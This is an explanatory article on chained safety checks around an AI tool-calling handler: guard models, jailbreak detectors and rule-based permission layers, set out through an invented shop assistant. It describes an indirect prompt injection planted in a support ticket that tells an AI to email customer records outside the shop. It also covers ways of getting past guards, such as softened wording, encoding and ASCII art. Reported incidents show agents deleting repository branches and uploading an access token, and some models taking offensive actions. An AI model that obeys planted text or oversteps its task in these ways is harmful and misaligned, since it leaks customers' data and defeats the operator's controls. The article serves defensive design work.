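# Chained safety checkpoints around an AI command handler

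## How a command handler works and where it can be checked

A command handler is a program that lets a language model act on a person's request. It passes the request to the model, runs the functions the model proposes, and returns an answer. Customer-support assistants and coding agents work this way. Because these programs can move money or delete files, developers often surround the model with checkpoints. A checkpoint inspects one item before it moves on and decides whether to allow it, allow it with a warning, block it, or send it to a person for review.

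### The loop

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant. A member of staff types a request: summarise ticket 4417, and refund the order if it qualifies. The shop's policy is to refund goods that arrived damaged, provided the customer reports the damage within 30 days. The assistant has four tools, which are functions the model may ask the handler to run:

- `read_ticket` returns the text that someone typed into the shop's public contact form.
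- `look_up_customer` returns a customer's name, address and orders.
- `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount.
- `send_email` takes a recipient and a message.

The handler first sends the model the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the request, and a description of each tool with its arguments. The model can reply in ordinary text or return a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and fills in the arguments. Here the obvious first call is `read_ticket` with the number 4417. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet, because the model only requests the call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its guide *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The handler's code extracts the arguments and runs the function. It then sends the model a new message containing the whole conversation so far, the tool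 call and the result.

The model may now propose a second call, perhaps `look_up_customer`, and then a third to issue the refund, each requiring another round trip. The loop normally ends when the model returns its final answer instead of a tool call, but a refusal or a length limit also ends it. OpenAI describes the same cycle for its models and, in its guide, advises developers to assume that one reply may contain several tool calls. A check that examined only the first call would miss the others.

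Some tools, such as web search, are an exception because they run on the model provider's servers. According to Anthropic's guide, execution is usually complete before the application learns of it. The operator's own checkpoint therefore usually cannot stop these calls.

### Where a check can stand

A checkpoint in the loop can check the user's request before the model processes it, a tool call before it runs, a tool result before it returns to the model, and the response before it reaches the user. The check on the tool call is the last chance to stop an action before it takes effect. Tool results often contain text that an outsider wrote. Microsoft lists the same four positions in the guardrails for Foundry, its platform for building agents, although the two tool positions are still in preview. OpenAI offers checks on inputs, outputs and tools, along with a pause for human approval before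 sensitive actions.

The Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such checks that Microsoft published in June 2026, divides the process more finely, into eight positions. It adds the start and end of a session, and the moments just before and after each call to the model.

An audit record runs alongside the loop and stores what the user asked, what the model proposed, what each checkpoint decided and what the handler executed. The record doesn't block anything itself, but teams can use it to tune the checks, among other things. *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends logging both the content and the assessment of every blocked item, because teams need them to find their false positives.

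A check in one position does not make up for a gap in another. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it, and that an agent may have other routes to the same effect. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an agent has a violence filter on user input and final output but none on its tools, so the software scans neither what the agent sends to a tool nor what comes back. According to AWS, teams most often miss content the agent retrieves from outside, because they validate only what the user types. Ticket 4417 is content of this kind, since the member of staff typed only its number.

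### Why the model's training is not enough

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to disregard instructions from untrusted sources. This training has improved and works much of the time, but the ticket contains an instruction that a model might still follow. The first half of the ticket is a complaint about a lamp that arrived cracked. Below it, whoever completed the form added a paragraph telling any AI assistant that reads the ticket to email customer records to an address outside the shop.

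This is an attempt at prompt injection, the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the request, and indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. The indirect form is a bigger problem for the shop because the attacker only needs access to the contact form, not to the assistant.

A model can mistake the planted paragraph for a legitimate order because it receives the system prompt, the request and the ticket as one stream of tokens, which are fragments of words. Labels show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model has only learned to give them weight. Anthropic's format even returns tool results to the model in a message with the user's role.

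In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone submits a database command through a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets a submitted value as a command. Language models have no such separation between data and commands, and he argues that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection lets the attacker do anything the agent's tools can do.

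*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without an enforced boundary. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks could become. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that training a model to respect separators is not enough, because attackers have tricked models trained this way into following instructions anyway.

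A different architecture might help. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) compares two versions of each of two small models, trained on the same data. One version merges the system prompt, user input and reply into one stream, and the other keeps them in separate streams. Separation improved resistance to injection without dedicated security training, but both versions remained vulnerable in a test where the attacker could try repeatedly to extract a single secret.

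Measured attack success rates vary a good deal with the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and someone with access to a public form can make many attempts.

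*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tests a mix of older and newer models, found a higher average, with an evaluator language model marking 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. More worryingly, GPT-5 often carried out the planted instruction alongside the real work, and it finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. In the shop's case, the member of staff could receive a correct summary and a correct refund without noticing that the planted instruction had also been carried out.

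The best recent results are much better. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reported that attacks on the model's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On Gray Swan's more general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the previous model. These results weaken any claim that training achieves little, but a 2% success rate is still uncomfortably high for a shop that handles thousands of tickets and relies on training alone. Anthropic does not rely on training alone against other kinds of misuse. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model, one of which has added cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone.

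The ticket is invented, but the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack on an Atlassian service-desk product in June 2025. A malicious support ticket carried the injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, describes leaks from Microsoft and Salesforce agents through public forms. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so its statement that attackers exploited the flaws in practice deserves some caution.

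### Harm with no attacker present

Agents also sometimes overstep while trying to help, a problem that even perfect resistance to injection would not solve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safety check for the company's coding agent, lists incidents from an internal log that happened without any injection. In one, the agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

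Harm from a command handler can thus begin with any of four sources:

- **A malicious user** asks for something that the operator forbids.
- **Injected instructions** turn the agent towards an outsider's purpose.
- **An honest mistake** leads the agent to act on the wrong thing, such as refunding a different customer's order with a similar number.
- **An overeager agent** understands the task and does more than anyone asked, such as refunding the customer's earlier orders as well.

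Anthropic's list for the coding agent includes the last three, but its fourth entry is a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not see this in practice. In a later review of cybersecurity incidents, published in September 2026, however, it called some of its models' actions misaligned. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Anthropic also found that the models never strayed from their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop the task, which looks closer to overreach than to a hidden goal. It judged the misaligned behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In the same month, Anthropic reported oversteps by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, again while the model was finishing the user's task.

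The source of the harm affects which checks can help. A scanner for planted instructions will not catch harm caused by an honest mistake. A check on the tool call can stop a wrongful refund whatever caused it, if the check can detect that the refund is wrongful.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A checkpoint can block something harmless or let something harmful through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks or flags. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Anthropic tested the check on its coding agent with 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work and 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Its published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

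| Items tested | Blocked | Let through | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 40 | 9,960 | False positive rate: 0.4% |
| 52 overeager tool calls | 43 | 9 | Miss rate: 17% |

The two rates have different denominators, so one cannot offset the other. The miss rate is also less reliable because it is based on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

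Most blocks can be mistakes even when the false positive rate is low, because harmful items are usually rare. If ten dangerous calls were mixed in with 10,000 harmless ones, this check would block about eight of the dangerous calls and 40 of the harmless ones, so about five out of every six blocks would be mistakes.

Designers can usually lower a check's miss rate by accepting more false positives, or the reverse. For instance, a check that blocks more readily misses less but raises more false alarms. AWS warns that false positives erode trust and push teams to weaken their guardrails or switch them off, which then raises the miss rate too.

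### Fixed rules and estimates

Some checkpoints decide by fixed rules, and others estimate with a model. For example, a rule might cap refunds at £100. It would reject a £120 refund every time, and anyone who read the rule could predict that. But the rule can't determine whether a cracked lamp falls under the shop's policy, or whether the member of staff meant this order. Those questions need a model, either a guard model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, or a judge model that reads the proposed action. These models can take meaning into account, but their verdicts are estimates, so they can wrongly block an action or wrongly allow one.

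Rules work best on structured items, such as a tool's name or a refund amount, and work badly on prose. David C cautions against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In *MAS-Guard*, a system of checks for agents, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) prefer fixed rules wherever code can test a requirement, and use models to assess what a message means.

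Models can also miss problems, depending on what information the handler gives them. Microsoft observes that classifiers often receive a piece of text with no information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read. A classifier given only the text of a refund confirmation might not be able to determine whether the ticket justified the refund.

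## Checking requests and answers for harmful content

The first checkpoint usually classifies the wording of a request before the model starts work on it, and operators often run the same check on the finished answer. The check looks for content that the assistant should not help with, such as bomb-making, fraud or threats. In the shop, it would block a staff member's request for an abusive email to a customer. The usual tool for this check is a guard model.

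### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model needs a written policy and a text to classify. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) prints nearly all of the input to its small Russian and English guard. The policy is a terse list of harm categories, including cybercrime, fraud, weapons and self-harm, and of attacks such as attempts to extract the system prompt. It exempts neutral legal, medical and news text unless that text enables harm. The conversation follows the policy, with each turn labelled as the user's or the assistant's, and then a line names the turn to classify. The guard answers with one word, "safe" or "unsafe".

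That word comes from a pair of numbers. Like any language model, the guard gives a score to every token it could produce next. The software takes the scores for the two permitted words and turns the difference between them into a probability:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"))

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and this guard labels anything above that as unsafe. An operator could lower the threshold to 0.3 to catch some of the harmful requests that the guard misses at 0.5, but the guard would then also block every harmless request with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

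Moving the threshold helps little when harmful and harmless items get similar scores. Oblakov and colleagues searched for a better threshold across three of their test sets and chose 0.532, which changed the guard's average result by less than 0.001. How reliably the guard scores harmful items above harmless ones matters more. A randomly chosen harmful item outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 98.5% of the time on one of their Russian tests and 88.8% of the time on an English test, and changing the threshold cannot close that gap.

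Some guards return more than two labels. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba, has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe" for content whose harm depends on the context. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe. The handler could also send controversial content to a person for review.

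A guard that receives only the request can classify what the user seems to want, but it needs the answer to classify what the model wrote. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard from the software company ServiceNow. In a conversation, this guard checks the assistant's answer for harmful content and the user's message for attempts at manipulation, and returns a separate label for each.

A long prompt can also make the check fail. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's prompt begins with the policy and ends with the turn to classify, so trimming it from either end removes text the guard needs. Even without trimming, the guard labelled a harmful request safe when about 80,000 tokens of filler surrounded it.

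### Three kinds of guard

Small classifiers such as Qwen3Guard, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma learn a fixed list of harm categories during training. Most have between half a billion and 12 billion parameters, so an operator can run them on its own hardware. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, near the bottom of that range, took a median of 14 milliseconds per check. However, an operator with an unusual rule may have to retrain the classifier to enforce it.

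Policy-reading guards follow written rules that the operator supplies with each check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the best-known open model of this kind. The shop could write a rule against revealing a customer's address to anyone except that customer, and change it later by editing a sentence.

General models can do the same job without special training. The operator sends the text to a model such as GPT-5.2 and asks whether the text is harmful. These models tend to be slower, and their results depend on how the operator words the question.

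Guards that read a policy have difficulty applying its exceptions correctly. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy and fraud, with three policies for each conversation. The simplest policies contain about 16 rules that a guard can consider separately. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The hardest policies have a similar structure but use invented vocabulary, so a model cannot rely on what it learned about safety in training. The table shows how often a model named exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

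| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The guard model almost never succeeded with a whole policy that contained exceptions. It did much better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and included the related exceptions. So it seems able to apply most rules but unable to handle their interactions. Asking about each rule separately takes more computation, though, since a policy of 29 rules needs 29 checks.

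These scores make the guards look worse than they would be as checkpoints. A typical conversation broke five to seven rules, and a guard that named all but one of them scored zero, although it would still have blocked the conversation. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model. The kinds of mistake are more worrying than the totals. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. The models also applied exceptions too readily, based on one phrase that resembled the condition. A shop that writes its own policy would be better off with a few rules that don't depend on each other.

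### How the three kinds compare

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three authors sells guards. They measured each system's detection rate (the share of harmful items it caught), false positive rate, delay and cost. Their request test contains 300 harmless prompts, plus 100 harmful ones in each of 11 categories, which range from chemical and biological weapons to self-harm and academic cheating. Some prompts are handwritten, some come from older datasets, and a language model generated the rest. A second test pairs requests with answers. The researchers ran both tests five times.

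In their first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than any other system. The researchers were suspicious of this result because a modified Mistral model had generated the synthetic prompts. When they paraphrased those prompts with a different model, the score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little.

Of the 24 systems that took the final request test, these five show the range:

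| System | Kind | Detection | False positives | Time per check |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | Trained classifier | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Policy-reading guard | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | Trained classifier | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |

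The difference in detection between the top two is not statistically significant, but Qwen3Guard was almost four times as fast. For plainly harmful requests, a small trained classifier can therefore match a much larger general model. Cost depended more on how the operator ran the model than on the type of model. Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when processing them one at a time and less than half a cent when processing them in batches.

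Much of Qwen3Guard's lead comes from its strict mode. In loose mode, the same model would have caught only 82.3% of the harmful prompts. The 0.0% was measured on 300 harmless prompts, so it is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.3%.

A guard's average detection rate can hide poor results in some categories of harm. In a single run, the moderation service analyze-text flagged 93% of the prompts about sexual content and 90% of the hate speech, but only 7% of the requests for help with hacking and malware. Operators should therefore check a guard's results on the harms that matter to them.

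Waibl and colleagues gave all the general models the same short prompt, which asked for a 1 if the text was harmful and a 0 if not. In a separate trial, a longer prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten percentage points more accurate and GPT-5.2 about eight points less accurate, so the ranking partly depends on the prompt.

Several systems did much better when they received the answer too. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 64.6% of harmful requests but 92.1% of harmful answers, and Llama Guard 4 rose from 70.4% to 82.3%. The two tests differ, since the second leaves out hate speech and uses only synthetic answers. Still, the results are a good reason to check the answer as well as the request. An answer check can also run while the model is still writing, which a later section covers.

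### Disguised and reworded requests

The order changed when Waibl and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. They used 13 techniques, including role play, encoded text and translation into less common languages, and added three other collections of jailbreak prompts. They also disguised harmless requests in the same ways and counted any that a system flagged as false positives.

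The specialised jailbreak detectors had a median false positive rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, catching 95.3% of the harmful prompts, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones.

Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors respond more to a prompt's unusual form than to its harmful intent. The harmless prompts support this, because their disguise was the only suspicious thing about them. Whether blocking such prompts is a mistake depends on the operator. Nobody at the shop needs to encode a refund request, so the shop might be happy to block anything in disguise. A coding assistant could not do that, because its users paste in encoded strings and odd file formats every day.

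The result is also limited because the specialised group contained only five dedicated detectors. The researchers did not run Qwen3Guard or the other content guards on jailbreaks. Two of the five detectors, Lakera Guard and PIGuard, did lead on injected instructions, which a later section covers.

Newer or larger versions of general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Almost every system struggled with ASCII art, which spells out text in pictures made of keyboard characters, and the median detection rate for it was 11.6%.

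Softening the wording of a harmful request can be enough to get it past a guard, and the model is also more likely to answer the softer version. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tests 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings from soft to blunt. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the soft ones. The model behind the guards tended to refuse the blunt versions but answered 340 of the soft ones. The four guards tested caught between 4% and 55% of those 340, depending on the guard.

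Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar weakness with new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts that Young created for the test. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. That may partly explain the gap, but the new prompts may also be harder, since many of them present a harmful request as business or research. Either way, a high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a guard will classify new requests correctly.

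### Harmless requests that guards block

BELLS-O's content tests include only clearly harmful and clearly harmless material. The researchers deliberately left out borderline cases, where a guard is most likely to block something by mistake. One common cause of these mistakes is a word with two meanings. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "kill" a computer process. Good guards can handle most prompts like this. The guard in that paper wrongly flagged 4.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a test set built around such words.

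Guards do much worse on harder tests. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran several guards on two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful: PHTest and the thousand hardest prompts from OR-Bench. Three of the guards also appear in BELLS-O. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each one flagged.

| Guard | BELLS-O requests | PHTest | OR-Bench, hardest prompts |
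|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.7% | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2.0% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.0% | 17.8% | 90.5% |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that led BELLS-O was not in this comparison, but the 4-billion-parameter version flagged 82.2% of the OR-Bench prompts. Llama Guard 4 flagged far fewer of them, but it missed almost 30% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard depends partly on the policy the researchers wrote for it.

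Manohararajah and Thangarasa are developing a chip and a guard to run on it, and their guard did well in the comparison, but other tests had broadly similar results. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards and found a median false positive rate of 58.3% on the hard OR-Bench prompts and 10.0% on XSTest. Their own guard did worse than the median on both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that 26% of a set of harmless prompts got no answer with an 8-billion-parameter guard in place, against 8% when the model had no protection.

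These tests contain far more awkward requests than a support desk would receive. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Anthropic's classifiers refused only 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shop's rate would depend on what its staff type. A pharmacy or a security company would have more harmless requests refused, because its ordinary work involves drugs or malware.

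Test results for the same family of guards can differ even on whether it blocks too much or too little. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, reports that the ShieldGemma models blocked harmless content much more often than they missed harmful content. In BELLS-O, the smallest ShieldGemma flagged none of the 300 harmless requests and missed about 82% of the harmful ones. The test items differed, and the prompts and thresholds may have differed too. Operators can learn more by running a guard on a sample of their own traffic and reading what it blocks.

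### Why a content check cannot judge an action

A command to delete a folder called `orders-2025` contains no harmful words. It may be what the user wanted, or it may destroy the only copy of the shop's records. A guard that receives only the command can't distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on what the user asked for and what the folder contains.

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right supplier the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review. No message in the exchange looks harmful by itself.

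One test of this weakness used pairs of agent records. Both records in a pair had identical messages and the same final tool call, but one lacked information in the tool's description, which made the call unsafe. A guard passed if it gave the unsafe version the higher score, so guessing would succeed half the time. All three guards did no better than guessing, although they correctly ranked more than 70% of pairs that differed in harmful content.

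The pairs cover only one narrow kind of unsafe action, but they show that a lack of information does not fully explain the failure. Jiao and Anderson could recover the difference from the guards' internal calculations with up to 94% accuracy, even though it did not affect the guards' verdicts. They built a detector that reads these calculations, and it scored 65.7 out of 100 on benchmarks it was not trained on. The best existing guard scored 61.1, so the problem is still far from solved.

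Text checks have some value for agents. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) ran four models through 400 scenarios with tools, some of them unsafe. Without a check, the models executed an unsafe call in 10.6% of runs. A check on text alone reduced this to 8.1%, and a check on the proposed tool call reduced it to 7.7%. The difference between the two checks could easily be due to chance. The researchers work for the company that makes the tool, so they had reason to hope for a clearer result.

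The averages hide large differences between models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text check cut unsafe calls from 8.0% to 2.4% and did better than the check on the tool call. Verma and colleagues explain that when this model refuses in words, it usually doesn't make the call either. For GPT-5.2, the text check only cut unsafe calls from 8.0% to 7.2%, while the check on the tool call cut them to 5.2%. A text check can therefore stop an unsafe action when the model's text reveals it, but an operator can't rely on the text to do so.

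The guard finds nothing about weapons, fraud or abuse in the shop's request about ticket 4417 and correctly labels it safe. It cannot detect the paragraph planted in the ticket, because it received only the ticket's number. Oblakov and colleagues state that their own guard likewise does not cover an instruction in a retrieved document that it never receives.

The guard also labels the answer safe, because the answer summarises a complaint about a cracked lamp and confirms a refund. If the model followed the planted paragraph, it emailed the customer records between the two checks, and neither check covered the text of that email.

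## Deciding by rule which tool calls are allowed

The planted paragraph in ticket 4417 can do damage only if the handler carries out its instruction to send an email. A permission check can block the email tool call before it runs. This check is usually a rule layer, which applies fixed rules to the tool's name and arguments.

### What the check takes into account

In outline, the check is a function of five things:

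verdict = check(user, task, tool, arguments, destination)

In the shop, the user is the member of staff and the task is the request about ticket 4417. The tool might be `issue_refund`, with an order number and an amount as arguments. The destination is where the money or data ends up. It is often one of the arguments, such as an email's recipient, but it is listed separately because it can determine whether a call is safe. For example, emailing a customer their own order history is harmless, but emailing it to anyone else is a leak.

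In their survey of 89 sources, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add the session, the time and evidence of where the data came from. They argue that a valid access token is not enough, because it shows which program is calling but not whether anyone authorised a particular refund.

Two principles of computer security apply to tool calls. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires, and complete mediation means checking every access at the moment of use. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces both to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Agent software often applies them only to the tool's name. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks that all controlled which tools the model could use but did not check argument values by default. Under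 those defaults, the shop could allow or block its assistant's use of email, but could not limit who it emails.

A careful policy also denies by default, so the check blocks any call that no rule allows. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, works this way. According to AWS, a Cedar rule that forbids a call also overrides any rule that permits it. The shop could therefore add a rule forbidding refunds on accounts under fraud investigation without rewriting its other rules.

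The check also has to use the right person's permissions. Suppose the assistant logs in to the payment system through a shared account that can refund any order. A worker with no right to issue refunds could then get one issued by asking the assistant. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with broad authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. The handler can avoid the problem by making each call with the rights of the person who asked.

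Those rights are still too broad for most tasks. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent with a person's login can reach everything that person can, but lacks the judgement that normally limits how the login is used. For example, an employee may be able to open every customer's record when the request concerns only one ticket. So a call should pass only if the user is allowed to make it, the operator permits it and the task needs it.

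Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda built a system in which the owner of the data sets an upper limit that an agent's developer can only lower. For example, if the shop's finance team capped refunds at £100, the support team could reduce the cap to £50 for its assistant but could not raise it to £200.

### A policy for the shop's assistant

A short policy for the four tools might read as follows:

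```
Block every call that no rule below allows.

allow read_ticket
  when ticket = the ticket named in the request

allow look_up_customer
  when customer = the customer on that ticket

allow issue_refund
  when the member of staff may issue refunds
  and  the order belongs to the customer on that ticket
  and  the ticket arrived within 30 days of delivery
  and  amount is £100 or less

allow send_email
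  when recipient = the address on that customer's account
```

The handler takes the customer, the order and the delivery date from the shop's database, because an attacker may have written the text of the ticket. Suppose the cracked lamp cost £45 and was part of an order worth £120. The model then proposes three calls:

| Proposed call | What the check finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` for £45 | All four conditions hold | Allow |
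| `issue_refund` for £120 | The amount is over £100 | Block |
| `send_email` with customer records to an outside address | The recipient is not the customer | Block |

In the second call, the model tries to refund the whole order because one item arrived broken. The rule blocks the call only because the total is over £100. If the order had cost £90, the same mistake would have gone through, because no condition checks which item was damaged.

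By the third call, the attacker has fooled the model into proposing the email they wanted, but the check blocks it because the recipient doesn't match the address on the customer's account. The check compares only these two addresses. It never processes the planted paragraph, so nothing the attacker writes there can change the result.

The rules also depend on each other. An attacker with a customer account could use a ticket to ask the assistant to send other people's records to the attacker's own registered address. The email rule would allow that recipient, but the attack fails because the rule for `look_up_customer` lets the assistant access only the attacker's own record.

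### Where the rules come from

Someone at the shop could write this policy by hand. Since March 2026, AWS has sold a service that enforces such policies. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules sit outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without modifying the agent.

Even short rules can contain mistakes. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only a user called John may process refunds, up to a limit described as "$500 or less". But the rule tests for an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Developers can describe a rule in plain English and have AWS translate it into Cedar, then check whether it is too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy. These checks can catch a rule that contradicts itself, but they can't determine what limit the shop intended.

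A general-purpose assistant handles too many kinds of task for anyone to write a policy for each. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the rules for each task, and ordinary code enforces them. For the shop, the model might start with a policy that allows only `read_ticket` with the number 4417. After the agent reads the ticket, the model proposes a new policy that also allows a refund for the customer's order.

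An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy is a narrowing when:

A(new) ⊆ A(old)

Progent automatically applies a policy change that only narrows which calls are allowed. If the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocks, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Adding the refund would therefore need approval, but restricting the email recipient to one customer's address would not. The planted paragraph might lead the model to try to add the outside address to the policy, but the solver would classify that as an expansion, and the approver could refuse it. In the experiments, only 6% of updates were expansions.

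*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model, but only to answer five multiple-choice questions about each call. MetaPermit then applies one fixed set of rules to the answers, so the model never writes a rule. The last column shows how a model might answer for the planted email.

| Question | Possible answers | Planted email |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false | True |
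| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Clear |
| Could the action do serious harm? | High risk, low risk | High risk |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | Supporting |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | Aligned, misaligned | Misaligned |

One rule blocks any call with misaligned arguments, which stops this email. Even if the planted paragraph caused the model to wrongly answer "aligned", another rule would block the call because it is high risk and the tool is only supporting. That rule could also block a harmless confirmation email to the customer if the model rated it as high risk. The model answers the first two questions from the user's request alone, so text in the ticket cannot affect those answers. If the model's reply is unreadable, the check blocks the call.

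*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) bases permission on where the authority and the data came from. The operator declares which tools the agent may use, and a person can approve a particular call. The approval covers only that tool with exactly those arguments, and by default it lasts 30 minutes or three uses. Text the agent reads can never create an approval. In one test, a file in the agent's memory contained a false claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools declared in advance, AGATE refused the refund call because it had no record of an approval.

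AGATE also stores fragments of what the agent reads and checks whether they reappear in outgoing calls. In the shop, it might recognise customer records in the body of an email, which the shop's own policy does not examine. This check applies even to tools the operator has broadly allowed.

### What the rules stopped and what they cost

Each team tested its system differently, so the rows below show what changed within each test and can't be used to rank the systems. Each arrow points from the result without the system to the result with it.

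| System | Test | Harmful outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten Cedar rules, with filtering of results | 71 tasks, four models | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| MetaPermit | 7,545 attacks, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9% → 0.1% | 62.8% → 53.9% |
| MetaPermit | 7,545 attacks, Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0.0% | 62.4% → 50.1% |
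| AGATE | 63 scenarios, two platforms | No overall rate | No overall rate |

The Cedar result comes from Millstone and colleagues, who tested agents on simulated versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. All the agents had six data-handling rules in their prompt, and half also had the rule layer. An outcome counted as harmful if protected data reached the model or appeared in its answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden change. In most harmful outcomes, protected data reached the model. Agents completed forbidden changes in 5.5% of runs without the layer and in none with it.

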